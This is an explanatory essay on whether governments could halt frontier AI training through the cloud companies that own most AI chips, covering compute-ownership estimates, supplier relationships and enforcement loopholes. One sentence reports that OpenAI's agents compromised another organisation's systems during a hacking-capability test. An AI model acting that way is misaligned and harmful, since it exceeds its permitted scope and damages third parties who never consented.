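# Could governments halt frontier AI training through the large cloud companies?

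## What would a halt have to stop, and why look to the cloud companies?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through the hardware it runs on. Governments already practise it in milder forms, such as export controls on advanced chips. A halt would be a much stronger measure. A government would order training of the most capable AI models to stop, and would send the order to the companies that own the machines as well as those that design the models. The idea is plausible because a few companies own most of the hardware. According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of theirs.

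Interest in such a power grew in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who increasingly think that progress may soon have to slow, though no lab can realistically slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international effort. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their reason was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A company that supplies several rival developers is an obvious place to look for such a tool, since one instruction to that company could stop all of them on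 the same day.

### Chips, clusters and their owners

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google designs its own series, called TPUs. Each computer holds several chips, and fast network links join thousands of these computers into a cluster. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

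Developers use clusters mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model, beginning with pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) could still treat everything after pretraining as a finishing stage that typically needs much less compute. But by August 2026 OpenAI was treating a single large reinforcement learning run as a frontier project in its own right, so a halt confined to pretraining would miss a good part of the training it is meant to stop.

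Large clusters have three kinds of owner. The hyperscalers, the five giants named above, use their chips for their own models and products, and all but Meta also rent many of them out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The third kind is a developer that owns the cluster it trains on. According to Epoch AI, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute, until SpaceX acquired it. These categories overlap. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

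### What stops and what keeps running

A halt is a government-ordered stop to frontier training runs, meaning the pretraining and reinforcement learning of models at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed size thresholds. Smaller experiments could continue, and existing models could stay in public use. In June 2026, by contrast, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, which took them away from their users.

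OpenAI carried out a small, voluntary halt during the same summer. Its agents had compromised another organisation's systems during a test of hacking ability, and there were early signs that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. Because the halt was voluntary, it is weak evidence about a compulsory one, but it shows that a developer can stop its biggest runs and keep a research programme going.

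OpenAI also paused some inference inside its research clusters. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts that can then be scored. Officials drafting an order that forbids "training" but exempts "inference" would need to specify whether producing these attempts counts as training.

Final training runs may also use a fairly small share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute. A halt would then leave more than three quarters of the compute in permitted use, and enforcers would have to distinguish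 permitted from prohibited uses within the same customer's account. Cutting the customer off would be far simpler, but it would also take down the public service.

Stopping training may not be enough. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference (running a trained model) and post-training (further training an existing model). They argue that limiting new training does little if developers have already trained dangerous systems, and that governments would then have to control how people run those systems. One reason they give for restricting inference is that existing models could automate AI research and keep improving the methods for training later models, even while large training runs are halted. A training halt therefore makes most sense while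 the risks from existing models are tolerable but those from the next ones may not be.

### Why compute looks governable

Barnett and his co-authors treat compute as the main point of intervention, and most writing on the subject agrees. Data and algorithms are poor alternatives because they are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them feasible to control.

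Outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, which draw a lot of power. Amazon has announced a machine with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's public inventory had reached more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction, by July 2026. Those sites account for only about 27% of deployed AI compute, so public tracking has not located most of it. A government with inspection powers should find more, but finding a building does not reveal what its tenants are running.

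Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, though in practice cloud companies cut off a customer through software, by closing the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates the technical feasibility of closing accounts as high because providers already do it routinely.

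Amounts of compute are easy to state and compare. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is rough, since real performance depends on the task, but a regulator can use it to set a numerical limit. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster exactly at its threshold would need at least eleven and a half days to complete a training run at the other threshold, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their peak speed.

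Finally, the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips. This is the best known of the four properties but probably the least useful for a halt, because pressure on ASML or TSMC affects the chips of coming years. An order that has to work within days must cover chips that are already installed, so it depends on who owns the racks that hold them.

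### The argument in five premises

Governments often regulate many people through the few firms that serve them. Banks verify their customers' identity and block suspect payments, and airlines check passengers and refuse boarding. Heim, Fist and their co-authors propose a similar role for cloud companies, which would help to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. They suggest, for example, that a provider should refuse compute for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. A halt would require more, since the provider would have to stop work already under way for several customers at once. The argument that it could do this depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

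1. Frontier training needs very large amounts of compute. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months for more than a decade. The premise would fail if someone trained a frontier model on a cluster small enough to escape notice, or if progress came to depend mainly on ideas that researchers can test cheaply. A cheap imitation of last year's best model would not refute it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, observe that the best models will probably stay with a few large actors for as long as scale keeps paying. The imitation would still matter to anyone who thinks last year's model was already too dangerous.

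2. Most of that compute sits with a few firms. This would be false if dozens of owners each had a cluster fit for a frontier run. Shares of the world total are only a proxy here, because a million chips scattered over small sites cannot easily do the work of a million chips on one fast network.

3. Those firms can see the relevant use and stop it. Developers would falsify this if they could make a training run pass for inference, or split it between providers so that none of them saw the whole. It would also be false, for the kind of halt described above, if a provider's only working control were to close the entire account.

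4. A government can compel the firms to act. The premise fails if no statute reaches a domestic company's training run, or if a court suspends the order for longer than the emergency lasts. It fails in another way if the data centres stand in a country that will not cooperate.

5. The developer cannot move elsewhere in time. A half-trained model is a set of files, and a developer that has kept a copy can resume on other machines. What would falsify the premise is enough spare, well-connected compute beyond the reach of the order, with an owner willing to rent it. There is certainly compute that the leading labs do not use; Epoch AI describes the amount as large. How much of it a displaced developer could get hold of is another matter. "In time" depends on the halt, too: a move that takes three months defeats a two-year halt and does nothing against a two-week one.

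A complete halt requires all five to be true. If one is only partly true, the result may still be useful, because a run that continues on a fraction of its former compute takes longer to finish, and some people who want a halt mainly want more time.

### Few addresses, or someone else at the switch?

If the second premise is right and a handful of firms own most of the compute, a government has to send orders to only a few companies. It needs fewer inspectors, and each recipient is a known company with a great deal to lose. But the company that receives the order may also be the developer training the model.

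When Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips, a separate company controls the machines. Amazon can cut off the run over Anthropic's objections and tell the government what it observed. When Google DeepMind trains a Gemini model on Google's chips, the owner and the developer belong to the same corporation, so an order to the cloud provider is an order to the developer. The same goes for Meta. Heim and colleagues insist that their rules should cover such companies, so that no developer escapes by calling its own use internal. That solves part of the problem, but it doesn't provide an outside witness, and the comparison with banking is persuasive largely because the bank and its customer are separate parties. For a developer that owns its chips, the government would need other sources of information, such as inspections, auditors placed inside the company, or employees willing to report a breach.

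Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier AI developer. It rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own, so the same order could require Google to shut down a rival's training run while the government relied on Google's word that DeepMind's had stopped.

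## How concentrated is AI compute?

The evidence for the second premise, that a few firms hold most of the compute, is fairly good. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The latest figure is already dated, because compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, all the chips counted in the end-2025 estimate provide only about two fifths of today's capacity.

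The share could have risen or fallen since then. Nvidia's sales to other customers were growing faster than its sales to the hyperscalers as 2025 ended, which would lower the share. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Most of those TPUs probably went to Google, which would raise it.

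Some sources give lower figures for the same date. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported on 10 April that the hyperscalers held "more than 60%", and Epoch AI's newsletter said "about two-thirds". These figures are probably lower because Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, having failed to subtract them from its "Other" category. The error, which Epoch AI corrected on 15 April, had added about 1 million H100e to a world total of roughly 20 million. The five firms' 14.2 million H100e is 71% of 20 million but 68%, or about two-thirds, of 21 million.

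Google is well ahead of the other four. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. The figures below for the other hyperscalers are Epoch AI's, as reported by Network World. The last row is the remainder, and the percentages are based on a total of 20 million H100e.

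| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

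Google alone owned nearly as much AI compute as everyone outside the top five combined. Its lead comes from its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million. The other four hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

### How Epoch AI arrives at these numbers

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI uses revenue, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many each chip designer has sold. It then estimates how many of those chips each owner has.

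Some chips are easy to attribute. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon, and every Huawei chip to China. The TPU rule worked through 2025 but no longer does, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and go to many buyers, so it is hard to estimate who owns them. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because, at a constant 11%, chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. It puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon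 and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7% to 8%.

Hyperscalers account for a slightly larger share of chips than of revenue, because the biggest buyers get a discount. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, they pay (1 − *d*) of the full price, while the average buyer pays (1 − *hd*). Each dollar they spend therefore buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

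CoreWeave's figure is probably the best supported in the table. In 2024 the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip including the surrounding equipment. For 2025 it disclosed only the megawatts, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the mix Nvidia was selling and the power each type draws. At typical rental prices, the resulting fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

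Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to express its uncertainty. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, works out the totals, and repeats this thousands of times. The published figure is the median of the results, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Using either end of it moves the five-firm share only between about 70% and 72%, because a TPU counts towards the world total as well as towards Google. The division of Nvidia's chips has more effect. Epoch AI estimates that the five firms own around 60% of more than 13 million H100e of Nvidia hardware. If the true figure were 55%, the five-firm share would drop to about 68%. It would take a much larger error to bring the share below half.

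### What the estimate leaves out

The Chinese row excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 9%. That is reasonably close to a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counting the smuggled chips would probably have little effect on the hyperscalers' 71% share, because most of the chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies and would therefore move from "everyone else" to China.

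The "everyone else" row is a bigger problem for an enforcer. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Dozens of neoclouds probably hold the largest part, and the rest belongs to state-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. The row's 3.3 million H100e would leave a serious gap in a halt if they sat in six big clusters, but would matter little if they were spread across a thousand small server rooms. The ownership data don't show how concentrated they are.

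Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start operating for weeks or months after that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if this delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. Chips in a warehouse can't train anything, but they could be installed well within a year, so officials enforcing a year-long halt would have to track deliveries as well as working clusters.

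Two smaller omissions from the totals are Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for itself.

### Two measures of concentration

The simplest standard measure of market concentration is the combined share of the largest few firms, which here is 71% for the top five. Economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from nearly zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

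Using the rounded shares in the table, the five hyperscalers contribute 625 + 289 + 156 + 121 + 25 = 1,216 to the index. CoreWeave adds 16 and xAI adds 9, for a total of about 1,240. The two remaining rows are groups with an unknown number of owners. They add almost nothing if they consist of very many small owners. If each were a single company, which is certainly false, they would add about 314. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,555, which is equivalent to six to eight owners of equal size.

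The index can change a lot while the five-firm share changes little. Five equal firms with 14.2% each would also hold 71%, but their index would be only about 1,010. If Google bought all of Microsoft's chips, the index would rise by 850, but the five-firm share would rise by only four percentage points, as CoreWeave moved into fifth place.

Neither measure is much help in planning a halt, because both were designed for questions about market power, where a firm with 4% of sales hardly matters. CoreWeave contributes about 1% of the Herfindahl index, yet its compute, equivalent to 850,000 H100s, is about half of what OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. A medium-sized owner who ignores the order to halt, or never receives it, may matter more to an enforcer than whether Google has 20% or 25% of AI compute.

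A firm's share of the total also doesn't show how much compute it has in one place. Oracle and the whole of China have similar totals in the table, but Oracle sent around half of the Nvidia chips it bought in the first three quarters of 2025 to a single campus in Texas, while the Chinese figure combines an unknown number of buyers. Oracle's compute is therefore more useful to a frontier developer and more important for a halt to cover.

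### Owner, user, building and country

That campus, the Stargate site at Abilene, also shows how many companies can be involved with one chip. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own all or part of the site. OpenAI apparently owns none of it. Epoch AI credits the chips to Oracle, which makes sense for tracking who controls the computers. But an official who wanted to cut the power or post an inspector there might need to talk to the site's owners.

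Even the ownership listed in the table is not definite, because Epoch AI assigns it informally, without a strict legal test. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. A technology company may also own a cluster outright but have pledged it as security for a loan. Lawyers drafting an order to halt training would have to work out who has the right to switch off the machines at each site.

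The amount of compute an AI developer uses can differ widely from the amount it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic use far more than they own, while Google DeepMind uses far less than its parent company owns. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of Google's 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips Google has but not how it divides them between DeepMind, cloud customers, and services such as search and advertising.

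Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. This group of chips differs from the 71% that the five American hyperscalers own, because those firms also build abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. The share that the five own and keep in the United States could be anywhere between 43% and 71%, though these limits are rough because the two estimates cover slightly different periods. An American order would have the strongest legal basis for chips in this overlap, but nobody has published its size.

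An AI chip can have an American owner and a Chinese user while being located in a third country. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centres outside China.

### How much of it do the frontier developers use?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had perhaps 20% to 30% of the compute in operation, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Epoch AI called these figures more tentative than its usual work.

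In firmer estimates published in September, the medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is 38% of world compute if 16 million H100e were in operation, and 51% if only 12 million were. The five developers' share was therefore probably less than half, but that depends on chips having gone into service within a few months of sale.

The definition of use is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't direct. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total and suggests that including it could raise the total by up to about 25%. The omission is reasonable when considering a halt on training, because OpenAI cannot switch those machines to research.

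A halt on frontier training therefore has to stop much less compute than the hyperscalers own. If final training runs took less than a quarter of the compute at all five developers, as they probably did at OpenAI, those runs used at most about 1.5 million H100e, or a tenth of what was operating worldwide. Extending OpenAI's pattern to the other four is a big assumption, and the share may be higher now that reinforcement learning runs have grown so large. Still, an order limited to these runs could leave most of the world's AI compute running, including the chips that choose advertisements and those that ordinary businesses rent through the cloud.

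If governments ordered Microsoft, Amazon and Google to stop only the training runs of five named developers, the order would not cover more than half of the world's AI compute, much of which sits in the same companies' data centres. This makes a halt less disruptive than it first appears, but also easier to get around. A sixth developer could rent the remaining compute, or one of the five could return through a partner. To prevent this, the order would have to forbid frontier training on every chip the three companies own, whoever the customer is, and they would have to check all their customers for prohibited runs.

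The other half is already used by smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% so far that year. A developer that lost its cluster would have to outbid existing users to resume training, which gives a halt some protection.

The leading developers will hold a larger share of the world's compute if they keep growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at 20%. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Spending so far is consistent with rapid growth. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion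 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the frontier developers held most of the world's chips, a displaced training run would have little compute to bid on elsewhere. The cloud companies would also have much more revenue at stake if a government ordered them to stop the run.

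## Which frontier developers rent their compute, and which own it?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and xAI mostly use chips owned by their own corporate groups. This division was fairly clear until late 2025, when Meta signed large cloud contracts. In 2026 Google started renting from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, and Anthropic began to arrange data centres for its exclusive use.

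| Developer | H100e in use at the end of 2025 | Chips from its own group | Outside suppliers by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | almost none | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | almost none | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 to 2 million | most | SpaceX |
| Meta | roughly 1 million | most | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
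| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | nearly all | Oracle, at least through 2024 |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI. For DeepMind, the lower end is the estimate given earlier, and the upper end is based on Epoch AI's guess in May 2026 that the lab used slightly under half of the roughly 4 million H100e Google had in operation. The figure for Meta is the weakest because it assumes that the frontier labs had about half of the company's 2.3 million H100e and that the rest were used to select posts and advertisements. The list of suppliers combines Epoch AI's research with the documents that SpaceX and Anthropic filed before they went public in June and November 2026. It is a minimum, because companies don't have to announce every rental.

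OpenAI's total is the best supported, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity, using the specifications of the Nvidia models OpenAI was probably running. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices gave a similar answer. Only forecasts are available for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, and outside forecasters expected it to reach 5 or 6 GW by December. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimated that this growth would roughly quadruple OpenAI's compute, to nearly 7 million H100e.

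Anthropic's 2025 figure depends partly on a guess in an internal OpenAI memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. Around 500,000 H100e of that was on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's building programme, projects 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Anthropic has already signed contracts for the 2028 amount. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 15 GW under contract by October but can match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular sites. Between a third and three fifths of Anthropic's contracted capacity therefore has no publicly identified site.

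Anthropic's prospectus also shows how it divides its spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay its three main cloud providers at least $121.3 billion (Google), $110 billion (Amazon) and $44.9 billion (Microsoft), even if it leaves the capacity idle. SpaceX could receive almost as much as Google. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, the first signed only in May 2026, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

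### A tenant stops when every supplier acts

If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, OpenAI could still use compute from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. How much a partial cut would delay a training run depends on the share of the developer's compute that the run needs (*f*) and the share that stays available after some suppliers have obeyed the order (*r*). If *r* is at least as large as *f*, the developer can move the run and continue at full speed by taking compute from its experiments or its public service. If *r* is smaller, the rest of the run takes *f*/*r* times as long.

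Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of compute from five suppliers, and its largest run needs a quarter of the total. If three suppliers obey an order to halt training, 40% of the compute remains and the run can continue at full speed. If four obey, 20% remains and a run with 100 days left would take 125, so the run stops only if all five obey.

This calculation understates the delay a developer would face. It assumes that all chips are interchangeable and connected by one fast network, but a training run written for Google's TPUs needs a good deal of engineering before it works on Nvidia hardware. A developer would also lose time copying files and finding faults on the new machines. A partial cut might therefore delay a run by weeks even where the formula gives no delay, which could be enough for a short halt but not for a long one.

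Drawing on Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, and that $5.0 billion of its compute that quarter came under short-term commitments. SpaceX received almost the same sum, $5.03 billion, from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed that the two sums are the same money.

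If they are, SpaceX accounts for about half of Anthropic's compute spending. Its share of the compute itself is smaller because short-term capacity costs significantly more, according to Anthropic. If SpaceX charges double the usual price, its share is about a third. An order that covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not SpaceX would leave Anthropic with between a third and a half of its compute. That is more than the quarter of its compute that OpenAI probably needed for final training runs.

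Anthropic has also built software that Forlini describes as a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across clouds. Anthropic developed it to save money and to depend less on any one supplier, but it would be just as useful after a partial cutoff. Ordinary inference can probably switch from one type of chip to another, though a half-finished frontier training run may not be able to.

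That creates a loophole in any order that still allows inference. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use its SpaceX chips mainly to answer subscribers' requests. If Amazon and Google obeyed an order to stop training and SpaceX did not, Anthropic could serve its users from Amazon's and Google's machines, which the order would permit, and train on SpaceX's without renting any new chips. The orders to different providers therefore have to come at the same time, and the ban on frontier training has to cover machines that now only serve users.

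### Counting the orders

A government would have to write to seven chip owners to reach the training runs of all five developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave supply compute to others. Google and SpaceX do too, but also train their own models. Meta supplies only itself. No company supplies all five developers, but Google would be the most useful to contact because four of them (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) use chips it owns.

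A government that went through the developers would have to send orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Three of these five companies are on both lists, so a government using both routes would send orders to nine companies.

There are fewer frontier developers than compute suppliers, which weakens the case for the cloud as the natural place to intervene. An order to Anthropic would cover every machine it uses, including any that officials don't know about, while orders to its suppliers would fail if the government overlooked one. If the law allows orders to developers, governments should start there. Orders to suppliers are a valuable backup if a developer delays, argues about definitions or cheats.

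Orders to cloud companies would reach only part of frontier developers' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 6 million for the five developers, so outside companies controlled the machines behind somewhat less than half of the total. That share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing fast. For Google, Meta and SpaceX, orders to outside suppliers would cut off only part of their compute at best. If Google, Oracle and CoreWeave all disconnected Meta, it would continue training on its own chips.

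The number of suppliers, now seven, will also grow. Anthropic has signed conditional agreements with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, and with the chip maker AMD. Some of this capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors report that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments of all kinds is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier's ability to borrow. If officials drew up a list of recipients today, it would still be accurate next month but could easily be wrong by 2028.

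### What changes when the developer owns the cluster

An enforcement point here means a company through which a government can apply a rule to others because they depend on its service. Meta is not an enforcement point for its own training, because it is the company that has to obey the rule. When a developer owns its compute, the government therefore has to address the order to the developer itself, and there is no second company that could carry it out.

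Having a separate cloud provider matters most when the developer has a reason to resist a halt. A developer that rents its compute can continue an illegal run only if its supplier is deceived or complicit, while one that owns its compute needs only its own staff. Google's size may help a little, because different people run its data centres and train Gemini. A halt could give the data-centre division its own legal duty and liability, although both groups answer to the same chief executive.

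Some company-owned clusters, including Colossus 2 and Meta's Hyperion, have outside investors. According to Epoch AI, such co-owners often hold their share through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one set of assets. Governments probably couldn't rely much on these investors in place of a cloud company. An investor in Hyperion has a claim on rent and property, but no obvious way to tell whether Meta's engineers are training a model or ranking advertisements. To halt training, officials would want to go to whoever operates the machines, though a second order forbidding investors to help restart the site could be useful.

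Governments could also try to halt training by cutting off electricity, even when a developer owns its entire data centre. This would stop permitted work along with the prohibited run, and it is becoming less dependable as data centres install their own generators. Better Data Center Project estimates that about a quarter of the power for Anthropic's contracted sites, some 2.5 GW, will come from on-site gas plants, which a utility can't switch off. Anthropic has itself bought commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators, so it may end up owning power plants even though it owns hardly any chips.

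Anthropic's plans are the best example of how hard it is becoming to say who owns a cluster. Under its new programme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, according to the prospectus. Forlini puts Anthropic's rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Yet the company presents the programme as a way to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and this, like earlier reports that it was buying TPUs, suggested a move to ownership. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

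So Anthropic still rents its compute, but from a different kind of owner. Augment Pulse describes one financing of roughly $36 billion, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone raise the debt for a special-purpose vehicle that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

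An order to the owner of those chips would go to a company that exists to hold them and repay lenders. It may have no engineers and no control over user accounts. The partner that runs the building could disconnect the machines, but it may know far less about the work on them than Amazon knows about a cloud customer. Anthropic would still legally be a tenant, but the outsider best placed to enforce a halt would have lost most of its usefulness. This arrangement seems more likely for the big independent developers than outright ownership, since it gives them dedicated machines without having to pay for them upfront.

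OpenAI also wants to invest in its own compute, according to an Epoch AI note, though its main suppliers were still Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave when the note was written. If OpenAI bought its own chips, the government could send fewer orders, because it would no longer have to write to five suppliers. It could more easily see who controlled the compute, but would have fewer ways to check what it was told.

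### Colossus 1: from private cluster to rented cluster

xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its own Grok models. At the start of 2026 it was the standard example of a cluster that no cloud company could switch off. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole of it. Quartz (2026) gives the size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's estimate that is about 300,000 H100e, nearly a third of what Anthropic may have been using for all purposes four months earlier.

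The deal grew quickly, according to both companies' filings, cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). By 12 June it covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby, for $1.25 billion a month. By October the companies had amended it, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything in December. The cited filings don't give a new chip count, but at the June price per chip, the October fee would pay for around 800,000 chips.

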